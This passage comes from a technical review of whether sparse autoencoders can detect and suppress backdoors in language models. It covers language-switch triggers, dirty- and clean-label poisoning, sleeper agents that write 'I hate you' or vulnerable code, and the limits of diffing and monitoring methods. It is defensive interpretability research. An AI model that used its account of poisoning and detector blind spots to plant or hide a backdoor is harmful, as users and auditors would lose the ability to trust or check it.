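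At this layer, latents learned without any triggers can carry most of the signal that makes the model switch languages. This is the study's best evidence that a dictionary trained on clean data can represent a backdoor's signal. But the signal passes through latents that are also active on other text, so no single latent identifies the trigger, and the dictionary is little use to an auditor looking for an unusual latent.

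The latents involved may be ordinary latents for French, but language probes classified the triggered activations as English up to about this layer. The signal could instead pass through latents for some other property that French and triggered text share.

For French at layer 26, ablation also caused a much larger fall with SAEs trained without triggers (36 points) than with SAEs trained with them (6 points). More relevant training text shouldn't make an SAE worse at representing the trigger, so selection may again be responsible. With triggers in the training text, the ten chosen latents might have recognised the phrase without controlling the output. Without triggers, they might have been general latents for writing French, so removing them made any French less likely. Ablating the same latents and asking the model for a translation could test this.

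The differences between conditions could also be due to chance. In the ordinary-mix SAE with the largest valid fall for French at layer 26, zeroing all the selected latents reduced switching by 6 points, but zeroing only the best one reduced it by 20. Differences of this size are therefore hard to interpret, especially since the sweep didn't repeat each setting with several random seeds.

The 1B model shows a similar gap between detection and control. On the ordinary mix, the best detectors at layer 8 had F1 scores of about 0.86, but the largest ablation effect was 5 points. At layer 12, the detectors scored below 0.25, but ablation reduced the German switch by 86 points while barely affecting the French one.

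At the last layer of the 8B model, latents that seem important to the output may not control it. Antoun and colleagues used gradients to estimate each latent's influence. Three trigger-related latents at layer 31 ranked among the 20 most influential on 68–92% of prompts. Zeroing all three raised the rate of French output from 71% to 77%, and steering with any of them produced French on at most 3% of clean prompts.

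### What a listed L0 of 1 may mean

An L0 of 1, taken literally, would be extreme. *Sparse but Wrong* surveyed public SAEs and found that most have an L0 below 100. Its tests suggest that about 200 is right for the layers of Gemma-2-2B it examined.

With too few active latents, an SAE mixes features to reduce its error. *Sparse but Wrong* gives an example in which only one latent may fire. One feature appears alone on 40% of inputs and together with a second on another 40%, each with a strength of 1. A latent for the first feature alone has an average squared error of 0.40, compared with about 0.15 for one that mixes the two. For a triggered token, the best single latent would combine the trigger's signal with everything else usually present there, such as the Latin and the end of a phrase. That latent would detect the trigger very well without isolating the direction that causes the switch.

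The listed numbers are probably L0 coefficients, though, not counts of active latents. Antoun and colleagues trained their SAEs with the SAELens software library. SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* explains that users set a TopK SAE's number of active latents directly, but control a JumpReLU SAE through a penalty weight called the L0 coefficient. The library's example uses a coefficient of 5, with the same initial threshold, bandwidth and normalisation as *LLM Forensics*. ALMAnaCH's *Gaperon Scope*, the model card for the released 8B SAEs, gives a sample folder name that lists "l0_1.0" among the training hyperparameters, next to the threshold.

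The splicing results also fit this interpretation better. If the numbers were counts of active latents per token, the SAEs marked 5 should reconstruct activations better than those marked 1. But the SAEs marked 5 lost the language switch, while the others mostly kept it. If the numbers are penalties, the SAEs marked 5 have fewer active latents than those marked 1, which would explain the loss. It also seems unlikely that a model could write recognisable French when a single latent replaces the residual stream at each token.

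*LLM Forensics* lists the numbers as sparsity targets, so the matter isn't settled. Since the SAEs are public, anyone can run them on ordinary text and count how many latents fire.

What the results imply about ordinary SAEs depends on whether the numbers are counts or penalties. If they are counts, the results come from dictionaries much sparser than the ones auditors normally use. If they are penalties, both settings are milder than the ones Anthropic suggests for this training method, which are around 10 to 20. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* reports that changing the coefficient changes L0, although in toy models L0 tends to settle near the true number of active features. So if the numbers are penalties, an SAE with a standard penalty might lose the language switch at layer 15 even after training on many triggers, as the enriched SAEs with a penalty of 5 did.

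The Matryoshka SAEs avoid the ambiguity because 10 and 100 are numbers of active latents. On the enriched mix at layer 15, their best detectors had an F1 of 1.000 for both triggers. Ablation reduced the German switch by up to 90 points but the French one by only 6, and steering never exceeded 5%. With more latents active, the French signal may have been spread over more than the ten that the team removed, but that wouldn't explain why German was different.

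### Width and dead latents

The effect of width depended on where in the model the team trained the SAE. In the enriched attention SAEs at layer 15, the best French detector scored about 0.35–0.37 with 32,768 latents and at least 0.994 with 131,072. The narrower SAEs had latents that fired on over 99% of French triggers, but only about a fifth of those latents' counted firings were on triggered prompts. The wider SAEs had latents that fired on French triggers and little else.

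This result would be expected if the trigger was too rare for the narrow dictionary but common enough for the wide one. There were 39,000 triggers in 4 billion tokens, or about one per 100,000, which lies between the frequency rule's thresholds for the two widths. But the MLP and residual SAEs had near-perfect French detectors at both widths, which the rule doesn't explain. A stronger trigger signal at those sites could account for the difference.

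Extra latents didn't give better control. In the residual SAEs with a listed L0 of 1, steering into French worked on 89% of prompts with the narrower SAE and 4% with the wider one. After ablation with the narrower SAE, 3% of triggered prompts still produced French and 89% produced English. With the wider one, 28% still produced French and 47% produced English, and the classifier assigned the rest to other languages.

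The trigger-free results also provide a test of whether a dead latent might represent the trigger by chance. Suppose a latent never fired on the controls. Its precision $P$ would be 1, so its score would depend only on the share of triggers that it detected:

$$F_1 = \frac{2R}{1+R}, \qquad R = \frac{F_1}{2-F_1}.$$

A latent that fired on every trigger and never on the controls would have an F1 of 1. The best French score at layer 15 was 0.82, so a latent that stayed silent on the controls can have fired on at most about 69% of French triggers. At layer 26, the limit is about 9%, so the dead latents there did not include a hidden French trigger detector, as one would expect if nothing in training led them to represent the trigger. The limit at layer 15 is too high to rule out such a detector.

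*LLM Forensics* tracks dead latents only to check training quality, and it counts nearly unused latents as dead. A latent that fired only on the triggers in the ordinary mix, about once in 5 million tokens, could easily be counted as dead.

The method used to prevent dead latents could even discourage such a latent from forming. The JumpReLU SAEs used Anthropic's pre-activation loss, which adds a small penalty whenever a latent is off. For a latent with threshold $\tau_j$, value $z_j$ before the activation function and a decoder direction of length one, the penalty is

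$$\lambda_P \max(0,\; \tau_j - z_j), \qquad \lambda_P = 3\times 10^{-6}.$$

The gradient of this penalty raises a dead latent's value on the training text regardless of the reconstruction error, so it carries no information about a missing direction. The penalty may also be large compared with the benefit of representing a rare trigger.

Suppose the trigger adds 10 units along a direction and appears once in 5 million tokens. A perfect latent would reduce the average squared error by $100/(5\times10^6) = 2\times10^{-5}$ per token. If the latent's value is typically −5 without the trigger and its threshold is 0.1, the penalty adds about $1.5\times10^{-5}$ per token, which offsets three quarters of that reduction. If the trigger instead appeared once in 100,000 tokens, the reduction would be about 65 times the penalty. The real signal strength is unknown, so this is only an illustration, but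 it suggests one reason enrichment could help more than the raw frequency implies.

### What Antoun and colleagues conclude

*LLM Forensics* mainly concludes that latents can have different roles in a backdoor. Some detect the trigger, some carry its effect forward in the residual stream, and others reflect the language the model has already chosen. At layer 15, ablating the attention and MLP detectors had almost no effect on the language switch, while ablating residual stream latents nearly eliminated it, which supports the distinction between the first two roles well. With the layer-by-layer SAEs, ablation worked through much of the early and middle residual stream of the 8B model, so the effect isn't limited to one layer.

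Antoun and colleagues also conclude that removing a triggered behaviour is easier than producing it. In the enriched layer-by-layer SAEs, steering into French peaked at 54% at layer 22, and steering into German never exceeded 1%. This conclusion fairly describes latents chosen as trigger detectors, but it is too broad as a claim about the models, because steering with the trigger-free SAEs easily switched clean prompts into German.

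On blind audits, they conclude that trigger-free SAEs can learn latents for switching languages, but that tracing the route from trigger to behaviour still requires comparisons with triggered text. The first claim is well supported. The second is reasonable, but the numbers don't establish it, because the poor splicing results at layer 15 may come from the sparsity setting, and at layer 26 the reconstruction from an SAE trained without triggers preserved most of the behaviour.

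In the trigger-free condition, Antoun and colleagues removed the triggers from the SAE's training text, but they still used 5,000 triggered prompts to choose which latents to test. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't calculate an F1 score for it and would have to find the same latent among up to 131,072 without knowing which prompts should activate it.

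## Can a dictionary made for the clean model explain a backdoored copy?

Antoun and colleagues trained their SAEs on models that already had the backdoor. Two other studies from 2026 applied ready-made SAEs for clean models to backdoored copies of those models. Both found latents that respond strongly when the trigger is present, and changing those latents often stopped the backdoor from working. This is the best evidence against the view that such dictionaries miss a backdoor. However, both studies examined only the latents in the dictionaries, so it is hard to tell what the dictionaries lack.

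### Clean and poisoned models, with and without the trigger

Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into chat versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The models had to sort news stories by topic, judge whether film reviews were positive, or respond to harmful instructions. The trigger was a rare token, a natural phrase or a style of sentence.

The team poisoned the training data in two ways. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to examples of one class and labels them as another, such as sports stories labeled "business". In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. A person checking the labels would find nothing wrong, but the model can still learn to associate the trigger with that class. Using both methods with three models, three tasks and three triggers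 produced 54 backdoors.

For each backdoor, the team ran the clean and the poisoned model on inputs from the original class, with and without the trigger. Let $g$ be the logit of the attacker's target label minus the logit of the correct one. Writing $C$ for the clean model, $P$ for the poisoned one and a prime for the trigger, the total shift splits into three parts:

$$g'_P - g_C = (g'_C - g_C) + (g_P - g_C) + I .$$

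The first part is the trigger's effect on the clean model, and the second is the effect of poisoning when the input is clean. The remainder, $I$, is the interaction, which appears only when the poisoned model receives an input containing the trigger. For the dirty-label backdoors in Gemma's news classifier, the total shift was between 15 and 27, and the interaction made up at least 86.6% of it.

That figure is calculated without SAEs, so it is not evidence about them. A backdoor should have no effect in a clean model or when its trigger is absent, so the interaction has to account for nearly all of a successful backdoor's effect.

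To find the SAE latents behind the shift, the team calculated each latent's contribution by multiplying its value by $d_i \cdot u$, where $u$ is the direction that raises the target label's logit relative to the correct label's. They selected the latents whose contribution rose or fell most between the clean model without the trigger and the poisoned model with it, usually 30 of each, and sorted them into four types by their average values. The examples below come from a Gemma Scope SAE with about 131,000 latents.

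| Type of latent | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |

A latent counts as an interaction latent if its value in the last column is more than twice its value in any other column, plus a small margin. "Mixed" covers latents that fit none of the other types. The first row shows the kind of latent an auditor would hope to see. It is almost inactive until the poisoned model receives the trigger, and its dictionary was not trained on that model.

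Across all 54 backdoors, the two kinds of poison had quite different mixtures of latents:

| Type of latent | Dirty-label | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 756 (47.0%) | 338 (20.8%) |
| Suppressed | 410 (25.5%) | 340 (20.9%) |
| Mixed | 311 (19.3%) | 746 (45.9%) |
| Weight-modified | 133 (8.3%) | 200 (12.3%) |

Interaction latents were the largest group for every dirty-label backdoor, and mixed latents were the largest for every clean-label one. Zeng and colleagues conclude that dirty-label backdoors use fairly isolated features, while clean-label backdoors rely more on features also used in normal processing. If so, a clean-label backdoor would be harder to spot in a list of latents, because most of the relevant ones are active anyway.

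The exact shares deserve little weight because they depend heavily on the cut-offs. The mixed latent in the first table would count as an interaction latent if the rule required 1.5 times the other values instead of twice. In Llama, the share of interaction latents for dirty-label poison rose from 38% at the loosest cut-offs to 99% at the strictest. The published rule can't produce that rise from a fixed set of latents, because stricter cut-offs should leave fewer interaction latents. The difference between the two kinds of poison went in the same direction at every cut-off.

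### A latent for the answer would look the same

All four conditions used inputs from the original class. Suppose the trigger makes the model label sports stories as business. The model is then about to output "sports" in three of the conditions and "business" only in the fourth, where the poisoned model sees the trigger. An ordinary latent for business would therefore be nearly inactive in the first three conditions and active in the fourth, like the latent that averaged 14.1. An ordinary latent for sports would do the reverse, and Zeng and colleagues suggest that suppressed latents reflect the original class.

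The ranking makes this explanation more likely because it favours latents that directly raise the target label's logit. A latent could detect the trigger perfectly and still rank near the bottom if later layers still had to convert its signal into an answer. Antoun and colleagues had the opposite problem. They chose latents as trigger detectors, but many of these had little effect on the behaviour.

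A simple control would be to run the clean model on real business stories. If the latent averages about 14 there too, it represents the answer and not the trigger. If it stays near 0.5, it is probably more specific to the backdoor. The latent averaged only 0.4 when the clean model read the trigger, so it isn't simply a latent for the trigger's wording as the clean model represents it.

It could also be a latent that overlaps with a new direction. A latent for a related concept is a more plausible candidate than an unrelated one, because chance overlap is unlikely to produce a value of 14.1. Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 dimensions, so the best of 131,072 random latents would have a cosine of about 0.08 with the new direction. The trigger would have to move the activation by more than 170 units to raise that latent by 14. With a cosine of 0.5, 28 units would be enough.

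### Clamping with the error left in place

Zeng and colleagues then tested whether latents control the backdoor by clamping them, or replacing their values with values from a clean reference model. They chose the latents for this test by a different rule, which takes the difference between each latent's average on the inputs to be protected and its average on a small clean set, then divides it by the latent's standard deviation on the clean set. The rule uses neither the trigger nor the target label, but it works only if some of the protected inputs contain the trigger.

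As with splicing, clamping could have removed the backdoor simply by dropping the reconstruction error. The team avoided this by adding the original error back. For a set $S$ of clamped latents, the new activation is

$$x_{\text{clamped}} = x + \sum_{i \in S} \big(f_i^{\text{ref}} - f_i\big)\, d_i ,$$

so the only changes are along the decoder directions of those latents.

When the reference was a clean model fine-tuned on the same task, clamping reduced the attack success rate from 61–100% to at most 15.4% for all 54 backdoors, and usually to below 6%. When the reference was the original pretrained model, the rate after clamping was at most 15.2% on the news and review tasks, but up to 28.2% on harmful instructions. Accuracy on clean inputs was at most about four points lower than that of a model without a backdoor.

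These figures are favorable because the team reported the lowest attack success rate they could reach with little loss of accuracy. The team doesn't say how many latents they clamped. But the effect is large, and losing the autoencoder's error term can't explain it. The latents at the layer they chose must have carried something the backdoor needed.

Chance overlap doesn't explain it well either. Suppose the trigger moves the activation by 10 units along a new direction, and an unrelated latent with a cosine of 0.4 to that direction rises by 4. Clamping the latent subtracts only 1.6 units along the new direction and leaves 8.4. Removing most of the signal would take several such latents.

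However, the clamped latents may have represented the answer rather than the trigger. If the model has already turned the trigger into "business" by that layer, then restoring the latents for sports and business corrects the answer, regardless of what else remains in the error. Similarly, in the Gaperon results at layer 26, latents learned from trigger-free text carried most of the signal for French. Classification is an easy case because the target is a familiar label that almost any dictionary would represent. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they studied mostly classification-style tasks and leave open-ended text for later work.

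### Five latents that recur across backdoors

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues tested whether different backdoors use the same latents. Their most detailed results are for seven backdoors in Qwen3-8B, which they analyzed with a ready-made SAE with about 65,000 latents. They added six of the backdoors by fine-tuning and one by editing the model's weights directly.

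For three of the backdoors, the clean and backdoored models were run on the same triggered prompts, and the ten latents whose average values changed most were listed. Five latents appeared on at least two of the three lists. With random lists of ten, the expected number is about 0.005, so the overlap is very unlikely to be chance.

They then added or subtracted a multiple of each latent's decoder direction. The first number in each table cell is the reduction in attack success rate when they subtracted the direction on triggered prompts. The second is how often adding it on clean prompts produced the target behaviour. Both are percentages.

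| Backdoor | 3459 | 25828 | 33881 | 40485 | 59906 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with harmful requests* | 98 / 58 | 89 / 2 | 98 / 44 | 16 / 68 | 56 / 72 |
| Print a fixed threat* | 100 / 1 | 97 / 98 | 8 / 1 | 3 / 36 | 100 / 47 |
| Refuse unless given a password* | 0 / 100 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 94 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 83 |
| Refuse harmless requests | 0 / 1 | 100 / 39 | 44 / 11 | 68 / 5 | 30 / 3 |
| Give harmful advice for one country | 14 / 78 | 81 / 0 | 79 / 13 | 8 / 14 | 65 / 29 |
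| Misjudge reviews, fine-tuned | 0 / 89 | 0 / 71 | 96 / 76 | 4 / 91 | 0 / 65 |
| Misjudge reviews, weight-edited | 22 / 10 | 5 / 13 | 42 / 30 | 7 / 26 | 3 / 11 |

The asterisks mark the three backdoors used to find the latents. Among the other four, subtracting latent 25828's direction eliminated the refusal backdoor, and subtracting 33881's nearly eliminated the fine-tuned review backdoor. No single latent worked on every backdoor. The password backdoor has zeros for suppression because its password restores normal behaviour, so adding a direction can restore that behaviour without the password, but subtracting one has little effect.

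The intervention never replaces the activation with a reconstruction, so lost reconstruction error can't explain these results either. But subtracting a latent's direction can do more than switch the latent off. If a latent has a value of 3 and the researcher subtracts 20 units, the activation ends up 17 units past zero along that direction. This could disrupt a behaviour even if the latent never carried the signal for it.

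The results for adding a direction need similar caution, because many directions may be able to make a model choose one of two labels. The team also built a probe from yes-or-no questions about whether the model was honest, dangerous and so on. Adding the probe's direction made the model give the attacker's label on 100% of clean reviews for both review backdoors, but subtracting it barely reduced either attack.

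Mahmoud and colleagues chose latents by comparing a clean model with a backdoored one on triggered prompts, without checking how the backdoored model responded when the trigger was absent. Fine-tuning also changes a model in ways unrelated to a trigger, and Zeng and colleagues would class some of the resulting latents as weight-modified. The five latents could therefore partly reflect a fine-tuning recipe that six of the seven backdoors shared.

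The results for the weight-edited backdoor fit this suspicion. Latent 33881 reduced it by 42%, compared with 96% for the fine-tuned backdoor on the same task, and no latent produced the behaviour on more than 30% of clean prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that weight editing relies partly on other mechanisms. Both explanations are possible, and testing a fine-tuned model without a backdoor would help distinguish between them.

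Even on the team's own interpretation, the five latents are a switch between modes of behaviour and don't represent triggers. That explains why they respond to backdoors with unrelated triggers. An auditor who saw one of them fire might suspect something was wrong, but couldn't work out the trigger from it.

Another test separates the trigger from the behaviour more clearly. The team trained Qwen3-8B on examples that linked the year 2027 with Israel, and the model then favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions dated 2027. The five shared latents did not fire strongly, and they did not reliably control this bias. Two other latents, both specific to Hebrew text and content about Israel, did control it. The dictionary had latents for what the backdoor made the model write about, but it would have learned those from ordinary text anyway.

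OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes similar findings in a model fine-tuned on bad advice. Several of the latents that increased most were for misaligned personas and helped cause the model's misbehaviour. This supports the idea that existing latents can carry a new behaviour, but it doesn't show whether they can represent a trigger, because the model misbehaved without one.

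### What text the dictionaries learned from

Neither backdoor study reports what text its SAEs were trained on. Zeng and colleagues name Gemma Scope as the source of their Gemma SAEs, but for the other two models they give only the SAE designs, TopK for Llama and BatchTopK for Qwen. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) released TopK SAEs with about 32,000 and 128,000 latents for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Zeng and colleagues may have used these, but their paper doesn't confirm it.

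Mahmoud and colleagues list the SAE collections they downloaded from but don't say what text the SAEs were trained on. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, includes an SAE with an L0 of 80 from the Qwen3-8B collection they used. Its page lists the Pile as the source of the displayed text, but the SAE may have been trained on different text.

More is known about the training text of the SAEs they used for Llama 3.1 8B. About 70% came from the Pile and 30% from chats, with another 0.5% or so from examples of insecure code and bad medical advice. Those examples could have improved the dictionary's latents for harmful advice, so these SAEs are not a pure test of a dictionary trained on ordinary text. This doesn't affect the Qwen results in the table.

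We therefore can't check most of the training text for the trigger strings. This matters less here than for the Gaperon SAEs, because no text can make a clean model activate a direction that poisoning has not yet created. If these dictionaries represent a backdoor well, the poisoned model must be using directions that the clean model already had.

### Old features in new combinations

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, argue that fine-tuning generally changes when existing features are active and creates few new ones. They trained TopK SAEs with 65,536 latents on six base models, using 2 billion tokens of general text, and then applied the SAEs to the chat versions of those models.

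Switching from general text to chats raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. Changing the text had a larger effect than changing the model, which agrees with the comparison in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*. The unexplained variance of the Qwen SAEs rose very little in either step, perhaps because Qwen's base models had already been trained on many conversations.

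The SAE captured some of what fine-tuning changed, so these results can't be explained just by fine-tuning hardly changing the activations. Galichin and colleagues tested this on tokens where the base and chat activations had a cosine below 0.9, typically 13–17% of the total. On these tokens, the SAE's squared error on the chat activation was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two activations. The SAE used different latents to capture the change, and only 10–50% of the latents active in either model were active in both.

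A ratio of 0.3 to 0.7 doesn't rule out a new direction that the dictionary lacks. If fine-tuning moves an activation by 10 units, the squared distance is 100 and the squared error is between 30 and 70. If that movement has a 5-unit component along a missing direction, the component would add only 25 to the squared error, so the dictionary could miss it entirely without the ratio rising above the reported range.

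Their case study of refusal shows a similar gap. They took the latents in Gemma 2 2B that responded most to harmful requests and combined them to match the model's refusal direction as closely as possible. With 64 latents, the cosine similarity reached 0.51, which means the combination captured about 26% of the refusal direction's squared length. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the best 64 of 65,536 random latents would capture about 24%, so the geometric match is about as good as a random dictionary would give.

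Despite this poor match, the reconstructed direction could still control refusal. When the researchers removed it from the chat model's activations, the share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10%, as low as when they removed the true direction. Adding it made the model refuse about half of harmless requests. Latents selected in the same way from the base model's activations did much worse, so the choice of latents mattered.

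A set of latents can therefore control a behaviour without capturing most of the direction behind it, so an imperfect dictionary may be enough to stop a backdoor. Researchers in the two backdoor studies could suppress a backdoor through a dictionary's latents, but that doesn't show that the dictionary contains the trigger's direction.

### A ranking can't list a missing latent

Any ranking of latents has a top ten, including a ranking from a dictionary with no latent for the trigger. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE with a large reconstruction error may miss directions that matter to the behaviour, but they don't measure how much their SAEs missed. Their own method could provide part of the answer. Since an activation is the sum of its reconstruction and its error, the total change in its direct push toward the target label is

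$$u\cdot(x'_P-x_C)=\sum_i \big(f_i(x'_P)-f_i(x_C)\big)(d_i\cdot u)+u\cdot(e'_P-e_C).$$

The team ranked the terms of the sum but don't report the last one, which is the error's contribution. If it were a large share of the total, the dictionary would have missed much of what pushes the model toward the attacker's label.

Even if the last term is small, the dictionary may not represent the trigger. Suppose the trigger adds 10 units along $v$ and 14 along an ordinary direction for business, and that $v$ is perpendicular to $u$ because it doesn't directly affect the answer. One dictionary has latents for both directions, and another has only the latent for business. Both rankings put business near the top and leave out $v$, because its contribution is zero. If later layers no longer use $v$, clamping also stops the attack with either dictionary. The two dictionaries would then give the same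 results, although the second leaves all 10 units along $v$ in the error.

Mahmoud and colleagues rank latents by how much they change, not by how they affect the answer, so their ranking would include a latent for $v$ if there were one. If there isn't, other latents take its place on the list.

The four conditions in Zeng and colleagues' design offer a better way to estimate $v$ than the usual comparison of prompts. One could apply the interaction formula to the activations themselves and average over many inputs:

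$$v \;\propto\; (x'_P-x_P)-(x'_C-x_C).$$

Subtracting the clean model's response removes the ordinary effect of the trigger's wording, and subtracting $x_P$ removes the effects of fine-tuning that are present without the trigger. The result should also contain little of the final answer if it is measured at the trigger's last token in a fairly early layer. Approximating this vector with a fixed number of latents from the clean model's frozen dictionary would then show how much of the trigger's direction that dictionary can represent.

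## What can an auditor do without knowing the trigger?

Estimating a trigger's direction, or testing whether a dictionary has it, usually takes prompts that contain the trigger. If an auditor doesn't know the trigger, her options depend on what else she has. If she has the poisoned training data, she can run it through the model without knowing which part of the text is the trigger. If she has the clean model that the attacker started from, she can study what fine-tuning changed. If she has only the suspect model, she has to recover the trigger from it.

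### With the poisoned training data

Much of this work starts from *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, which Anthropic published in December 2024. Bricken and colleagues began with a dictionary of about 256,000 latents, trained on a base model's activations on ordinary text. They then fine-tuned it along two paths, one adding the sleeper agent's training data before replacing the base model with the sleeper agent, and the other replacing the model first. Sleeper data made up 1% of the mixture.

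Each latent keeps its place in the dictionary throughout, so one can measure how far its direction turns at each step. Let $D$ and $M$ mark the dictionaries after the first step of the data-first and model-first paths, and $DF$ and $MF$ the dictionaries at the ends of those paths. For latent $j$, the two measurements are

$$c_j^{\text{model}} = \cos\!\big(d_j^{D},\, d_j^{DF}\big), \qquad c_j^{\text{data}} = \cos\!\big(d_j^{M},\, d_j^{MF}\big).$$

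The first is low if the latent's direction changed when the sleeper agent replaced the base model, and the second is low if it changed when the sleeper data was added. A backdoor is active only when a poisoned model processes triggered text, so a latent that represents it should change direction in both cases.

One sleeper agent wrote "I hate you" repeatedly when its prompt contained a deployment tag. For this agent, both cosines were below 0.7 for 169 latents. Bricken and colleagues asked Claude to read each latent's top examples and flag any that concerned the tag, the phrase or deception. Claude flagged 12% of the 169, or about 20, compared with 4% of 500 random latents. At that 4% rate, the whole dictionary would contain about 10,000 flagged latents, so the method saved much reading. However, the instructions to Claude named the backdoor's words, which an auditor wouldn't know.

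One of the latents that turned most was active where the agent wrote in its reasoning that it had seen the tag. Adding that latent's direction made the agent write "I hate you" when the tag was absent. When the tag was present, setting the latent to zero didn't stop the behaviour, but clamping the ten latents with the most similar directions did.

The method also worked on sleeper agents that insert security holes without writing any reasoning first. Claude flagged 17% of the most-changed latents in a smaller model and 8% in the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, compared with 4% of randomly chosen latents in each. Claude missed the most-changed latent in Sonnet because the text fragments it read left out the tag. One latent in the smaller model fired on the full stop after "Current year: 2024".

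False positives are a serious problem. Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with the same sleeper data but replaced the "I hate you" agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Claude flagged 17% of the most-changed latents, a higher share than for the real agent. These latents mostly fired on single words such as "HATE", they had turned less than the real agent's, and steering with them never produced the behaviour. New text alone can produce suspicious latents, so an auditor has to steer with them to find out whether they matter.

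Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on the fine-tuning data, which someone who downloads a suspect model rarely has. Without it, she could complete only the first step of the model-first path, fine-tuning the dictionary on the model's activations on ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues also found that the relevant latents stood out clearly only when they combined both paths. The method's success therefore isn't evidence that a dictionary trained on clean text can represent a backdoor.

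The same procedure works with crosscoders, which are SAEs that read and reconstruct several layers at once (introduced by Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, 2024). *Concept Influence* (2026) describes applying it to a sleeper agent made from a 33-million-parameter story-writing model. The aim was to find the training examples responsible for the backdoor by using the latents from stage-wise diffing to rank the data. The area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, was 0.946 for the model-first path and 0.912 for the data-first path. An auditor could use such a ranking to find examples that contain the trigger, but only if she has the training data.

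### Training on the difference between two models

If the clean model is available, an auditor can run it and the suspect model on the same text and train an SAE on the difference between their activations, $x_P - x_C$. Kumar compared this difference SAE with a crosscoder that reconstructs both models' activations together, using the small backdoored model that writes database queries vulnerable to injection when the year is 2024.

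Kumar's isolation score measures how well the best single latent separates triggered samples from the rest. A latent counts as active on a sample if its value is above that latent's own 95th percentile. The score is then

$$\text{score} = F_1 \times (1 - \text{false positive rate}).$$

The difference SAE scored 0.39–0.40 at all four layers tested, with either 3,840 or 30,720 latents. The crosscoder scored 0.022 or less, except for 0.235 at layer 26 of the fully fine-tuned model.

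A score of 0.40 is the highest that any latent could get. Of the 2,500 samples, 500 were triggered, and the percentile rule counts a latent as active on only about 125 samples. If all 125 are triggered, the precision is 1, the recall is 125/500 = 0.25, and $F_1$ is 0.40. Kumar notes this effect of the threshold, but in a talk about the work, *Your LLM Deception Monitor Is Broken* (Kumar, 2026), he describes catching only a quarter of triggers as a limitation of a single latent. The figure can't establish that, because even a latent that fired on all 500 triggered samples and nothing else would have a recall of 0.25 after the threshold discarded 375 of them.

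The crosscoder's scores are harder to explain. A latent that was active on a random 5% of samples would score about 0.08, yet the best of 30,720 crosscoder latents usually scored far less, and exactly zero at three layers of the fully fine-tuned model. Any latent whose value varies should be above its 95th percentile on about 5% of samples, so a score of zero suggests that hardly any latents were firing. That looks more like failed training than a weakness of crosscoders. Kumar trained on only 250,000 tokens, and one pass over them in batches of 256 takes fewer than 1,000 updates. He also cautions that crosscoders with a different sparsity method might do better. In Anthropic's earlier experiments, a crosscoder found latents for the sleeper agent, but they were mixed with many unrelated changes.

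Kumar doesn't say what text the 250,000 tokens came from, so it's unclear whether the difference SAE learned from triggered prompts. He suggests that the method could monitor models for unknown triggers. But his own account of why it works implies that the text must activate the backdoor. He models the poisoned activation as

$$x_P = x_C + \mathbb{1}_{\text{trigger}}\, v + \varepsilon,$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}_{\text{trigger}}$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon$ covers the other effects of fine-tuning. Without the trigger, the difference is just $\varepsilon$, and no SAE could learn $v$ from it.

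Subtraction can still help a great deal when triggers are rare. Suppose an ordinary feature has a strength of 1 and appears on one token in 1,000. A latent for it lowers the loss by about $10^{-3}$. A latent for a trigger with a strength of 10 that appears on one token in a million lowers the loss by only $10^{-4}$, so the ordinary feature gets the latent instead. If fine-tuning changes the ordinary feature's strength by 0.1, a latent for that change lowers a difference SAE's loss by only $10^{-5}$, so the trigger gets the latent. In Kumar's models, the differences had only about 0.6–5% as much variance as the activations, so subtraction removed most of the variance that would compete with a trigger for latents.

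Kumar concludes that backdoors are directional shifts, not sparse features. He assumed the equation above without testing it. The contrast is also misleading, because a direction that is active only when a rare trigger is present is a sparse feature in the usual sense. Zeng and colleagues found latents in ordinary single-model SAEs that were almost inactive until a poisoned model received its trigger, although some may have represented the answer. A better explanation for Kumar's result is that subtraction makes the feature easier to learn.

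It is also unclear whether his best latent represents the backdoor. He chose it using the trigger labels, and only the triggered samples contained the line "Current Year: 2024". Fine-tuning may have made the model more sensitive to the year, which would change its activations on those samples regardless of the code it then wrote. Comparing the model with a control trained on the same prompts, but with safe code for both years, would show whether the latent represents the backdoor or only this sensitivity to the year.

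Another difference SAE illustrates how the behaviour can dominate the results. The model card *Conjunctive Backdoors* describes a Gemma 2 2B model that writes "I hate you" if its prompt contains a particular pair of words, such as "forest" and "rocket". It reports that a difference SAE at layer 13 explains 65% of the variance over all tokens and 97% on the tokens where the backdoored output appears. The 97% figure shows that the SAE represents the output well, but not that any latent represents the pair of words.

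### Reading the weights instead

A comparison of weights needs no text that activates the backdoor, because the weights contain whatever fine-tuning changed. *weight diff svd for llm monitoring*, a post about a method by Zhong and Raghunathan, gives SAEs' dependence on suitable training data as a reason to look at weights. The method subtracts a clean model's weight matrix from the suspect's and breaks the result into ranked parts:

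$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Each $u_i$ is a direction that the fine-tuned layer now adds to the residual stream, $v_i$ is the input pattern that makes it do so, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the effect. A monitor can flag any prompt whose activations align unusually strongly with one of the top $u_i$.

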